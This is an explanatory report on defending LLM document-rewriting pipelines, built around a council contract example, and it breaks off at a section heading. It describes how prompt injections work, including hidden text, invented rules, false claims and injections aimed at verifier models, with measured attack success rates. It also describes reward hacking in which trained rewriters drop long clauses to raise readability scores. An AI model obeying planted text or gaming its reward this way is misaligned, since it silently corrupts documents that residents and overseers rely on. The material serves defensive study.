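# Separating generation from verification in document-rewriting LLM pipelines, as a defence against prompt injection and reward hacking

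## How a document-rewriting pipeline works and how it can be subverted

A document-rewriting pipeline is software that uses a large language model (LLM), a program that continues text by predicting what comes next, to produce a changed version of an existing document. Public bodies and companies use these pipelines to put official letters into plain language, translate documents, remove personal data before a release, and propose edits to contracts. The organisation running the pipeline often did not write the documents, and the people who did may care a good deal about how they are rewritten.

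An outsider can plant text in the document that makes the model depart from its operator's task, which is called *prompt injection*. Training can also teach a model to score well on a measure of its work without doing the work the measure was meant to assess, which is called *reward hacking*. The two have different causes and remedies, but a reader of the finished page may be unable to tell which occurred, or whether either did.

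### From source text to published page

Swindon Borough Council, in the south-west of England, built a pipeline of this kind to produce Easy Read documents, which use short sentences, large type and pictures for people with learning disabilities. According to the Cabinet Office's *Simply Readable*, a guide for other councils, the tool has handled real documents since 2023, and Edinburgh, Newport, Southampton and West Berkshire have adopted it. It sends the text to Claude, Anthropic's LLM, and uses a separate Amazon service to translate into 75 languages. The tool costs about a penny a page, compared with about £120 at specialist agencies. The Local Government Association's case study, *Swindon Borough Council*, reports a turnaround of under 30 minutes, compared with weeks for older methods.

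Council staff review the output and amend it where needed, according to Swindon Borough Council's *Council using AI to help people with learning disabilities*. The AI rewriting costs a penny a page, so the staff review is probably the most expensive part of the process, and a council with thousands of pages to publish will be tempted to let software do more of the checking.

Suppose a council does the same with its supplier contracts, so that residents can see what each supplier has promised. One contract has 40 numbered sentences. Sentence 31 is the penalty clause, under which the supplier owes the council money for every week it delivers late. The supplier planted sentence 23, a request to leave the penalty clause out of the plain-language version.

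Code extracts the contract's text from the file. The extracted text can differ from what a person sees on the page. Sentence 23, for example, could be white type on a white background. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two AI assistants an algebra quiz with five printed questions and a sixth that was in the file's text but not visible on the page. Both assistants solved all six. The test was very small, but it shows that the officer who skims the contract and the model that rewrites it may not be reading the same text.

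Next, code assembles the *prompt*, which consists of the council's instruction (rewrite this in plain language, keep every obligation) followed by the 40 sentences. The prompt goes to the *generator*, the model that produces the rewritten text. The generator processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words represented as numbers. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one and adds it to the end, and this repeats until the new version is complete.

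A *verifier* then accepts or rejects the result. The verifier may be ordinary code, which can check that every sum of money in the contract also appears in the rewrite, or another model that compares the meaning of the two versions. The council publishes the rewrite if the verifier accepts it and any officer who looks at it agrees.

### Why planted text works

*SoK*, a survey of prompt injection (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), represents the model's input, or *context*, as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where *s* is the operator's standing instruction, *u* is the user's message, and *d* is the data (emails, web pages, uploaded documents). The model should follow *s* and *u* and treat *d* purely as material. But only the notation separates the three. The generator receives them as one sequence of tokens, and any token in it can influence the next one generated.

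Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which a visitor to a website types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database engine can never execute what the visitor types. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that LLMs may never have an equivalent fix, because they don't distinguish commands from data and only predict the next token. Developers can tag the data and train a model to resist instructions inside it, but he regards both as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security organisation OWASP, likewise said at a trade conference that the model processes a single sequence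 and nothing in it reliably enforces who may give instructions (Infosecurity Magazine, *Infosecurity Europe*, 2026).

In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, after Google moved Google Translate to its Gemini models, users found that certain input made it answer a question instead of translating it (The Decoder, *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*). Switching back to the app's Classic mode avoided the problem (Android Authority, *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate*, 2026). In *indirect* prompt injection, such as sentence 23, the attacker only leaves text in something that another person will feed into the system.

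*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) defines planted content as an injection when its source uses it to influence a decision that the source has no right to determine. This fits contracts much better than recognising injections by their wording, as misplaced commands. The supplier could drop the request and write, falsely, that the penalty clause has lapsed. That sentence contains no command, but it may still cause the rewrite to omit the clause. If the supplier instead lies about the size of its own workforce, that is ordinary misinformation, since the supplier is the proper source for the figure, and a faithful rewrite will repeat the lie.

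People also seem to plant false facts more often than instructions. Mondaq's *AI Prompt Injections* cites a study of nearly 200,000 résumés, about 1% of which contained hidden text for screening software. Over 90% of those insertions were invented skills and job histories with no instructions.

### The attacker

From here on, the attacker writes part of the document and controls nothing else. The supplier cannot edit the council's prompt, change the pipeline's code, or alter the generator's *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) calls this attacker the external-content adversary. Any text the attacker could have written or altered is *untrusted text*. For the council, that means the whole contract, because its code cannot identify in advance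 which of the 40 sentences the supplier tampered with.

Swindon's tool is open source, so a supplier could read exactly how it works. A supplier with several contracts could also compare the published versions with the originals and adjust its next attempt. A defence therefore has to withstand an *adaptive attack*, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

Zhang and colleagues built 90 simulated cases in which the attacker is a vendor, a buyer or an outside programmer who controls only their own content. They ran the cases on five models working as *agents*, meaning the models could call tools such as a refund form. With no defence in place, the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, averaged 17.0%. It ranged from 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1. Neither model was new when the paper came out. Attacks succeeded in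 15.0% of attempts when the text directly stated the outcome the attacker wanted, 18.6% when it made a false claim about the current state of affairs, and 21.2% when it invented a rule.

None of the 90 cases is a contract rewrite, though in 38 of them the damage lay in free-form content such as an email body, which is fairly similar. The researchers also paired each attack with a task that was sure to reach the targeted decision. A supplier can count on that too, because the council rewrites every clause. A success rate of one in six is only a hint about the contract pipeline, but it is too high to ignore when the sentence takes almost no effort to write.

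### Three kinds of harm

**An unwanted action** is possible only if the model has some power to act. In 2025, researchers showed that a flaw called EchoLeak allowed one prepared email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak confidential data without the victim clicking on anything. Infostart's *Rejtett parancsokkal is vezérelhető a mesterséges intelligencia, és súlyosak a következmények* (2026) explains that the email could sit in the mailbox until the user asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email as a relevant source. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. If the council's generator could open other files and send mail, the supplier might use sentence 23 to try to get a competitor's prices, which would not be possible with a generator that can only return text.

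**A corrupted rewrite** needs no tools. Fogel argued at the same conference that the practical risk has moved from bad answers to chains of real-world actions. He is surely right about agents, but a rewriting pipeline's product is its answer, so bad answers still matter there. Infostart describes a history professor in the United States who hid a line in an assignment so that any AI tool would mention Madagascar in an essay on the industrial revolution. Madagascar appeared in the answers of 32 of 35 students, though Infostart notes that this was not a controlled experiment. Infostart also suggests that an attacker could make a company's assistant omit an unfavourable contract term. That example is hypothetical, but it is almost exactly the council's problem. Such an omission is harder to spot than a stray mention of Madagascar, because a resident who reads 38 tidy sentences about a supplier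 has no reason to suspect that a penalty clause ever existed.

**A corrupted verdict** results from an attack on whatever judges a document. Job applicants who hide text from recruiters want this outcome, as did academics who put invisible text in their manuscripts to influence reviewers who used an LLM. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examines those manuscripts and reports that injected content can control such reviews almost completely, with agreement rates of up to 90%. However, hidden text had no effect in the paper's own test when the user had explicitly asked for criticism.

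Litigants have tried it as well. Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, describes a Brazilian petition with a planted line meant to soften the court's AI review. The court's system caught it. Smith also describes a Connecticut claimant who hid text in his filings and lost his right to file electronically, and adds that the opposing solicitor is the person most likely to run such a filing through an LLM. The council's own pipeline is exposed in the same way, because a verifier model that compares the rewrite with the original has to read the original, including sentence 23. The supplier's sentence could therefore cause the rewriting model to remove the clause and then cause the verifier to approve the removal.

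### The same omission without an attacker

The penalty clause can disappear even without sentence 23. The cause then lies in *reinforcement learning*, a form of training in which a model produces outputs, something scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This score is called the *learned reward*, whether a trained model or a simple program computes it.

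Jeong, Park and Yu (2026), in *Right at My Level*, trained a small LLM this way to simplify text for language learners. The model wrote eight versions of each passage, and the reward for each version was a weighted sum of three scores. The first measured how far the version raised the share of words at or below the learner's level. The second measured whether the version's sentences and the original's implied each other, and is the only one of the three that protects the content. The third was a larger model's rating of how natural the version was. Training then favoured the higher-scoring versions.

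Suppose the council's vendor had rewarded readability alone. A standard measure, Flesch Reading Ease, is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word),

and higher means easier. Nothing in the formula depends on what the text means. If 39 sentences of the contract average 20 words and the penalty clause runs to 60, deleting the clause brings the average down from 21 words to 20 and adds about one point, before counting the long legal words that leave with it. A generator that collects such points over thousands of training documents will learn to drop long clauses, and penalty clauses tend to be long.

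Parkar, Marimuthu and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in *RLDE*, where they trained an editor on essays by learners of English, rewarding readability, fluency and grammar and penalising drift from the original meaning. With the full reward, reading ease rose by 10.1 points and the texts kept 97% of their length. Without the meaning penalty, reading ease rose by 14.2 points, but the texts shrank to 55% of their length and the score for retained meaning fell from 0.93 to 0.62. This is one preprint about a very small model, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to a modern LLM, though their direction probably does. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), a model rewarded only for its final label cut its explanations from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50. Rewards can also encourage padding. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a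 model that listed more and more emotion words because each extra word was another chance to match the answer.

A penalty for changing the meaning helps, but it is averaged over the whole document, so a small deletion barely affects it. A contract that loses one sentence in 40 keeps 97.5% of its sentences, but the missing ones may be the only part the supplier cared about.

### Three separations

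Removing sentence 23 from the file would stop the supplier but would not fix a generator that has learned to drop long clauses. A better reward would fix that generator, but the contract would still be vulnerable to the supplier. David C's advice on prompt injection is to assume the model can be confused and to use ordinary code to limit what it can do when it is. The same approach applies to reward hacking and leads to three separations. No known study has tested all three together on document rewriting, so the evidence for each comes from the setting in which it was studied.

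The model that reads the contract has no tools and chooses no actions, and the components that can act never receive the supplier's text directly. This separation is meant to prevent unwanted actions.

The generator may only propose edits from a fixed set, not return free-form prose. Each edit is tied to a numbered sentence, so a sentence cannot disappear unless an explicit edit removes it.

The pipeline judges the rewrite with a verifier that was not used to train or select the generator, because a generator trained against a verifier can learn which errors that verifier misses.

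## Training the rewriter to ignore embedded instructions

In the simplest version of the council's pipeline, one model reads the contract, decides what to change and writes the plain-language version. Only its training keeps it from obeying the instruction in sentence 23, so the obvious remedy is to improve that training.

There is a good case for training the rewriter to ignore embedded instructions. A council that rents its model gets whatever resistance the developer has trained into it without changing its own code, and can use the same model to rewrite both letters and leaflets. Training a separate model for a single job can also work. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier method of this kind, Jatmo, with an attack success rate below 1%, but Jatmo's users need a new model for every task. Adding a warning about injections to the prompt takes almost no effort, but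 it fails against the best attacks.

### Obeying one channel

Standard training teaches a model to follow instructions anywhere in its input, which Chen and colleagues regard as a core cause of prompt injection. StruQ changes both the input and the training. An ordinary program puts the operator's instruction in one section and the document in another, and marks the boundary with reserved tokens. It deletes any imitation of those tokens from the document and repeats the search until none remain, so the document's supplier cannot forge a boundary.

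The model still has to learn the difference between the instruction and data sections. The researchers left half of a standard training set unchanged. In the other half, they inserted a second instruction into the data section of every example that had a data section. The correct output always answered the operator's instruction, so the model learned to follow the instruction section and treat the data section as material.

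This training was tested on two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. Before training, the best handwritten attack succeeded 96% of the time against both. After training, no handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time, and the quality of the models' ordinary answers barely changed.

Attacks written by software succeeded much more often. Planted text that another LLM wrote to suit each task succeeded in 9% of attempts on the trained Llama and 36% on the trained Mistral. An automated search that used the model's own weights reached 58% and 56%. The researchers think these attacks worked because they fitted the task, whereas the planted text in training was generic. A supplier could carry out the LLM-written attack with a chatbot subscription, but the search requires a model whose weights are public. Later defences were also vulnerable. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October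 2025), Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

*SecAlign* (2024) introduced a different training signal. StruQ shows the model only the right answer, while SecAlign shows it a pair, one answer that follows the operator and one that follows the planted text, and trains it to prefer the former. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) refined the recipe:

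1. Take a task and its document, and plant a second task at a random position in the document.
2. Record what the original model writes for the first task when the document is clean. This is the preferred answer.
3. Record what it writes for the second task. This is the rejected answer.
4. Train the model on the tampered document, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the original model as the reference point.

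The model itself generates both answers, so training should change little apart from which instructions it follows. Placing the embedded instruction at a random position presumably keeps the model from learning to ignore instructions only at the end of a document. The defence adds no computation after training.

However, the preferred answer comes from a document that never contained the planted text. That is harmless if the task is to say whether an email is a sales pitch. If the task is to rewrite a contract, the model learns to leave out sentences that look like instructions, and contracts contain many of these, such as "The supplier must notify the council within five days".

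### Labelling each token by its origin

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) object in *Origin Is All You Need* that StruQ and SecAlign still leave the model to work out whom to obey. Their *provenance-aware transformer* builds the boundary between sources into the network. The application labels every token with its source: 0 for the operator, 1 for the model's own output, 2 for the user and other trusted text, and 3 for untrusted text.

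A transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs, represents each token as a list of numbers called an *embedding*. In a step called *attention*, each position then draws information from earlier positions, and a score determines how much it draws from each. The new design adds the label to the embedding and also changes the score between positions *i* and *j* to

a(i, j) = q(i)·k(j)/√d + B(r(i), r(j)).

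The first term is the usual attention score, which depends on what the tokens contain. Here *q* and *k* are lists of numbers computed from the two tokens, and *d* is the length of each list. The second term, B, depends only on the labels *r(i)* and *r(j)*. B starts out strongly negative wherever the model's output or trusted text would draw on untrusted text, so hardly any information passes. Rewording the planted text does not change its label.

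On Llama 3 8B, the attack success rate fell from 32.5% to under 1% on tests resembling the training data, and to nearly zero on three unfamiliar test sets. An adaptive search with full access to the weights succeeded 1.44% of the time, compared with 50.71% on the undefended model. Most of that drop came from the training examples, since the search succeeded only 3.19% of the time against a model trained on the same examples without the new components. The components mattered more against a second adaptive attack, which succeeded 19.69% of the time against the model without them.

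These results don't transfer to the council. In the training data and the held-out test set, only the planted passage was labelled untrusted, which required knowing where it was. The council can't pick out sentence 23 in advance, so it would have to label the whole contract untrusted. Zhang, Huang and Gu acknowledge that the design suppresses legitimate text with that label as thoroughly as it suppresses an attack, so the generator would have very little of the contract left to rewrite.

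### Executed, dropped or kept

An attack success rate misses this kind of damage because it measures only whether the model obeyed the planted text. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that also records what happened to that text. The model has to list names of some type in a passage in 310 of the 1,168 cases, count them in 307, translate in 278 and edit in 273. The editing cases are the closest published match to the council's job.

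Each case contains a planted trivia question with a distinctive answer. In one editing case, the operator wants a section heading changed in a scientific paper, and the question is "Who created Star Wars?" If "George Lucas" appears in the output, the model *executed* the question. If the heading changes and the question remains, the model *processed* it, which is correct because the operator didn't ask for the question to be removed. If the question has disappeared, the model *ignored* it. A model can also keep the question and answer it, so the executed and processed rates overlap. Some outputs, such as refusals, match none of the three.

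The researchers tested 15 models, several of which now have newer successors, in 48 configurations that varied the reasoning settings and included four added defences. On average across these configurations, models answered the planted question in 37.2% of editing cases, dropped it in 32.5%, and kept it without answering it in 27.4%. They did better at translation, keeping the question unanswered in 53.0% of cases, and better still at listing names, at 72.9%.

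The editing results for some of the configurations are below. DefensiveTokens is a defence that puts five special tokens in front of the input.

| Configuration | Executed | Dropped | Kept as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% | 16.1% | 40.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with Meta-SecAlign | 1.1% | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DefensiveTokens | 1.1% | 65.6% | 28.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.3% | 9.2% | 47.6% |
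| Llama 3.3 70B with Meta-SecAlign | 0.7% | 52.7% | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 23.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.4, most reasoning | 12.5% | 41.4% | 41.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.1% | 52.7% | 37.0% |

On the smaller Llama, Meta-SecAlign reduced the attack success rate, the usual measure, from 55.3% to 1.1%. But the model deleted a sentence from more than half of the documents, and it kept the sentence hardly more often than before. A council that chose this model on attack success rate alone would publish contracts with missing sentences.

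If the rewriter drops sentence 23, readers lose the evidence that the supplier tried to tamper with the document. The larger worry is that a model with this habit will also drop genuine clauses phrased as commands. The study planted questions rather than contract clauses, so it does not measure how often that happens.

The question's position strongly affected whether models obeyed it. In editing, they obeyed it in 48.6% of cases when it came at the start of the document and in 15.4% when it was somewhere inside. They dropped the question in 32% to 34% of cases at every position. Sentence 23 is therefore in one of the safer positions, but the supplier chooses where to put it.

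The study's overall *fidelity* score is 100% minus the share of dropped questions, so an output that obeys the attacker can still count as faithful. Llama 3.3 70B has the highest fidelity, 96.5%, but executed 52.2% of the planted questions across the four tasks. The editing figures above avoid this problem because they give each outcome separately. The researchers checked their automatic labels against human judgement for translation, with 89.9% agreement, but not for editing. The attacks were fixed in advance, so an adaptive attacker would probably raise the execution rates.

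Models seem to drop embedded questions largely because of what their training rewards. Hermon and colleagues trained the smaller Meta-SecAlign model further on 2,894 pairs from the counting, listing and translation cases. The pairs ranked processing embedded instructions as text above ignoring them, and ignoring them above executing them. On the editing cases, which the model had never trained on, the share of questions kept as text rose from 43.2% to 80.6%, the share dropped fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and the share executed fell from 1.1% to 0.7%. That is a big improvement for so few pairs, though about one document in six still lost a sentence.

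A model that cannot tell whether a passage is an attack has to risk one error or the other. Hermon and colleagues work out when dropping the passage is the better bet. Let α be the probability that the passage is an attack, C_sec the cost of obeying an attack and C_fid the cost of losing genuine text. Dropping is better when

α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec).

If the model can make payments, obeying an attack might be nine times as harmful as losing a legitimate sentence, so the model should drop any sentence with more than a 10% chance of being an attack. The council's generator can only return text. An attack by the supplier could at worst remove the penalty clause, and a false alarm could remove the same clause, so the two errors are about equally harmful and the threshold is 50%. Few sentences in a real contract are more likely than not to be attacks, so the council's generator should drop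 few of them. A developer who trains one model for both customers has to use a single threshold, and will probably choose one suited to payments.

### Whether the separation can be perfect

Better training might keep improving these numbers, but Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it can never guarantee that they reach zero. Their argument applies when trusted and untrusted text pass through the same network, no tamper-proof mechanism keeps them apart, and the model's security decisions (whether to refuse, use a tool, route a request elsewhere or write to memory) come out of that same network. A perfectly secure model would make the same decision for any two untrusted texts with the same meaning, however an attacker had encoded them.

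The argument starts with the fact that a word has the same embedding whether the council or the supplier wrote it. Anything that tries to tell the two sources apart from the model's internal numbers will therefore make mistakes. With equal amounts of both, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce identical patterns of numbers and 1 if the patterns never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the best possible detector is wrong 5% of the time. For single words the overlap is certain. Deeper in the network, where each position has absorbed its context, Pant and colleagues assume it.

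Untrusted text reaches the security decisions through attention, which the model needs in order to use the document. An attacker can also encode the same meaning in infinitely many ways, and training covers only finitely many of them, so good behaviour in training does not prove that the model will handle the others safely. The researchers conclude that no defence working entirely inside the shared network can guarantee perfect security.

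That conclusion about guarantees seems right, but the proof's last step, that the model's decisions will differ on some untested wording, doesn't follow. The proof shows only that the training examples can't rule this out, so a model might still handle an untested wording well.

Training can still be useful despite the theorem. Pant and colleagues say that imperfect defences are worth having, and in their small experiment two open models refused all five attacks. The theorem is compatible with a model that follows half of planted instructions and with one that follows 1%, and the second is far better.

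A model can also fall outside the theorem's conditions and still be unsafe. Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE, which gives instructions and data different embeddings from the first layer, as an example of the separation they recommend. When Hermon and colleagues tested ASIDE on Llama 3.1 8B, the model still executed 13.9% of the planted questions in editing.

The theorem's biggest limitation for the council is that it covers security decisions, not the wording of a rewrite. The contract is supposed to influence every sentence of the plain-language version, so no design can remove that influence and still produce the rewrite. But the contract should not affect whether the pipeline opens another file or sends an email. Pant and colleagues exempt systems in which something outside the model makes those decisions, and a council can build such a system around any generator without retraining it.

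## How grammar-constrained decoding works and what it guarantees

A generator computes probabilities for the next token, and separate software picks the token. In *grammar-constrained decoding*, the software first blocks every token that would break a formal grammar, a set of rules that defines exactly which texts are well formed. Even if the generator follows sentence 23 completely, its output must still fit the grammar.

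Suppose the council wants a list of the sentences that place a duty on the supplier, so that code can later check the rewrite against it. The grammar allows only a bracketed list of numbers from 1 to 40 in ascending order, such as [4, 12, 31]. The generator cannot return a message, a command for another program or the number of a sentence that doesn't exist, such as 41.

### Blocking tokens one at a time

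The software repeats four steps for every token:

1. A *parser*, a program that checks text against a grammar, reads the output so far.
2. The parser works out the set A of tokens that may come next. In the definition that Hammal, Zweigenbaum and Corro (2026) give in *Suffix-Constrained Greedy Search Algorithms for Causal Language Models*, a token belongs to A if adding it leaves the beginning of at least one legal text. The token that ends the output belongs to A only when the output is already complete.
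3. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero. As *XGrammar-2* (2026) explains, it does this by changing the token's *logit*, the raw score behind its probability, to minus infinity.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks a token.

If p(v) is the model's probability for token v, the new probability is

p_G(v) = p(v) / (sum of p(u) over all u in A) for v in A, and 0 for every other token.

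Suppose the output so far is "[4" and every token is a single character. The grammar allows the next character to be 0 (making 40), a comma or the closing bracket. The model assigns these probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and spreads the other 0.4 over characters that the grammar forbids, such as the 1 that would make 41. The three allowed probabilities add up to 0.6, so the software divides each by 0.6 and picks the next character with probabilities of about 0.17, 0.5 and 0.33.

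Researchers call this step *masking*. It does not change the model's weights, and it works with any model that writes one token at a time, provided the software has access to the probabilities. Geng, Josifoski and colleagues noted in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) that rented services such as OpenAI's did not expose them. Vendors now sell masking as a "structured output" option, so a council that rents its model can enforce only the constraints that the vendor's version supports.

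Masking also doesn't guarantee that the output is complete. It ensures that the output can always be completed, but a pipeline has to limit length, and a list cut off before its closing bracket is invalid. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) presents a decoding method that produced valid output for every JSON schema tested, on every model, but took about as long as repeatedly generating output and checking it. A simpler check is enough for a council, whose code can reject any list that doesn't end in a closing bracket.

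### Which rules a grammar can express

The council's list of sentence numbers needs only a *regular* grammar, which a program can enforce with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. Because the numbers must be in ascending order, the state is little more than the last number written. If they could come in any order but never twice, the program would need a separate state for every combination of numbers already used. For 40 sentences, that is 2⁴⁰ states, or about a trillion.

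Contracts also have clauses inside clauses, and a regular grammar can't match opening and closing brackets to an unlimited depth. A *context-free* grammar can, because its rules can refer to themselves. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2024) gives an example for arithmetic, in which an expression is a whole number, two expressions joined by a plus sign, or an expression in brackets. The parser keeps a stack of the brackets still open. Most masking software accepts context-free grammars, and developers often use them for JSON, a format for data with named fields and nested lists.

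Some useful rules are hard to express even this way. The council might require any record of a "penalty" clause to state an amount that matches the contract. Requiring an amount is manageable when there are only a few clause types, but whether it matches depends on the contract, and ordinary code can check that far more easily after the model has finished.

### Fitting tokens to grammar symbols

A grammar for the list uses symbols such as "number", "comma" and "bracket". The model's tokens come from common strings in text, so they often don't match those symbols. One token may contain a comma and the space after it, while another contains only the first digit of a number.

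Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call a token that covers several symbols a *bridge token*. Some masking software checks one symbol at a time and blocks bridge tokens, even though the grammar allows the text they produce. The model then has to write in an unfamiliar sequence of tokens, and its answers get worse. Mistral 7B's accuracy on school maths problems answered in JSON was 41.5% without a grammar, 30.8% with this kind of masking, and 41.8% with DOMINO, the researchers' own program.

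DOMINO goes through the whole vocabulary before generation starts. For each point at which a symbol could be partly written, it records which symbols each token would complete or begin, and stores the results as a tree. During generation, the parser removes the branches that are illegal at that step. The researchers call the method *minimally invasive* because it intervenes only when the chosen token would make a legal ending impossible. Masking doesn't change an answer that would have been legal anyway.

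Tokens smaller than a symbol cause a different problem. After the token "3", the model may have finished the number 3 or begun the number 31. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how SynCode, another masking tool, handles this with a parser and a *lexer*. The parser tracks the structure of the list and advances only when a symbol is complete. The lexer tracks the characters inside the unfinished symbol, so it can rule out a second digit that would make 41 before the parser advances.

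This process repeats for every token, and a vocabulary can contain more than 100,000 tokens. DOMINO's preparation removes nearly all the delay, and in some tests generation ran almost twice as fast as without a grammar. Complicated context-free grammars can still be slow. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) groups tokens that a grammar treats identically and runs the parser once per group, which cut the added work by a factor of 9 to 45 compared with the leading engine. For a list of 40 numbers, speed shouldn't affect the council's decision.

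### How masking distorts the model's choices

Even a correct mask can lead the model to choose the wrong label from those the grammar allows. Suppose the council wants a label for sentence 31, the penalty clause, and its grammar allows only "Additional terms" and "Charge for delay". Without the mask, the model would probably write "Additional payment for lateness", which describes the clause well but isn't an allowed label. If the model starts with "Additional" under the mask, it can only finish with "terms", and the clause gets the wrong label.

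It therefore gives "Additional" a probability of 0.9 and "Charge" 0.1. After "Additional", the only legal continuation is "terms", with a probability of 0.01. After "Charge", the only legal continuation is "for delay", with a probability of 0.9. (Treat "for delay" as one token.) The model's own probabilities for the two complete labels are

- "Additional terms": 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009
- "Charge for delay": 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

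If the council ran the model without a grammar and discarded every answer that wasn't on the list, about 9% of the remaining answers would be "Additional terms" (0.009 / (0.009 + 0.09)), and about 91% would be the correct label.

Masking reverses these odds. Both first words are legal, so the mask leaves them at 0.9 and 0.1. After the software picks "Additional", it blocks everything except "terms", which raises that word's probability from 0.01 to 1. The penalty clause therefore gets the wrong label 90% of the time. *Greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely token, would get it wrong every time.

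The error occurs because masking checks whether a legal ending exists, but not how likely the model is to reach one. Özgü and colleagues give an example in which a model writes five binary digits uniformly at random, and the grammar accepts only 00000 and the strings that start with 1. Each of the 17 legal strings should have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

The distortion disappears if every allowed token is equally likely to lead to a legal ending. A council can get closer to that by listing the permitted labels in the prompt, so that the model rarely starts a description it will not be allowed to finish.

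### Correcting the probabilities

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) named this problem in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* and aimed to make legal outputs appear as often as the model's own probabilities imply. The exact correction multiplies each allowed token's probability by the chance that the model would finish with a legal text if it continued without the constraint. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls that chance *expected future grammaticality*. In the example, it is 0.01 after "Additional" and 0.9 after "Charge", so the correction restores the 9% and 91%.

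For longer outputs, nobody can compute this chance exactly, because it means adding up the probabilities of every possible ending. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates it from earlier attempts. It begins with plain masking, which treats every allowed token as certain to lead to a legal ending. If its first attempt produces "Additional terms", it finds that 99% of the probability after "Additional" fell on illegal tokens, and lowers its estimate for that word from 1 to 0.01. On the next attempt, "Additional" has a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and "Charge" has a weight of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the wrong label has a chance of only about 8%. After an attempt that starts with "Charge", the estimate for that word falls to 0.9 and the odds are exactly right.

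The correction takes a couple of attempts with two labels. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* reports that ASAp can need thousands of samples with real grammars before its estimates begin to converge. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp works well when a few errors account for most of the lost probability. When there are many different errors, ASAp has to encounter each one before it can correct for it.

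Özgü and colleagues found a faster approximation. They generated 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar, recorded the parser and lexer states at every token, and noted whether the finished output was legal. They then trained a very small model on these records to estimate the chance of a legal ending from the current states and the candidate token. Its corrections brought the output four to five times closer to the target distribution than plain masking did. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with masking, compared with up to 20 times as long for ASAp. The tests used only database queries and formulas about binary numbers, so they provide little evidence about ordinary prose.

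All these corrections restore the model's own probabilities, which may be wrong. If sentence 23 has led the model to treat the penalty clause as just an additional term, even a perfect correction will reproduce that mistake.

### Training the model to fit the grammar

Instead of correcting the probabilities during generation, Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, trained the model so that its likeliest legal token would usually lead somewhere sensible. For each training input, the model writes three outputs under the grammar. A fourth comes from *beam search*, which develops several partial outputs at once and keeps the likeliest. A frozen copy of the original model then scores all four, without the mask:

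r = (1 − λ) × direct/σ₁ + λ × reverse/σ₂

The *direct* score is the average log-probability of the output's tokens given the input. The *reverse* score is the average log-probability of the input's tokens given the output, so it is higher when the output preserves more of the source. The constants σ₁ and σ₂ put the scores on a similar scale, and λ, usually 0.5, sets the balance between them. Training raises the probability of outputs that score above the average of the others in their group.

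Scoring without the mask is important because, under the mask, "terms" has a probability of 1 after "Additional", which makes "Additional terms" look like an excellent answer. Without the mask, its direct score is ln(0.009)/2, or about −2.4, compared with −1.2 for "Charge for delay". Training would therefore favour the right label without a human having to supply it.

The researchers tested three sizes of Llama, from 1 to 8 billion parameters, on translating English into written labels for signs, classifying scientific abstracts and listing the names in a text. Training raised scores by an average of 9.8 points over greedy masking on the untrained model, and generation took no more computation than before. In some cases, beam search on the untrained model did better than training. On the name-listing task, the untrained 8B model scored 0.857 with beam search, while the trained model scored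 0.787 with greedy decoding.

The reverse score looks useful for contracts, since a reader can't reconstruct a penalty clause from a rewrite that omits it. But like the averaged penalty for changed meaning, it would barely change if a single clause were missing. Each score also rewards a shortcut when used alone. The direct score favours uninformative outputs, and training on the reverse score alone cut the 8B model's result on the name-listing task from 0.752 to 0.597. Each new grammar also requires new training, which would be a heavy burden for a council that may add a label next month.

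### Whether the software can enforce the rules

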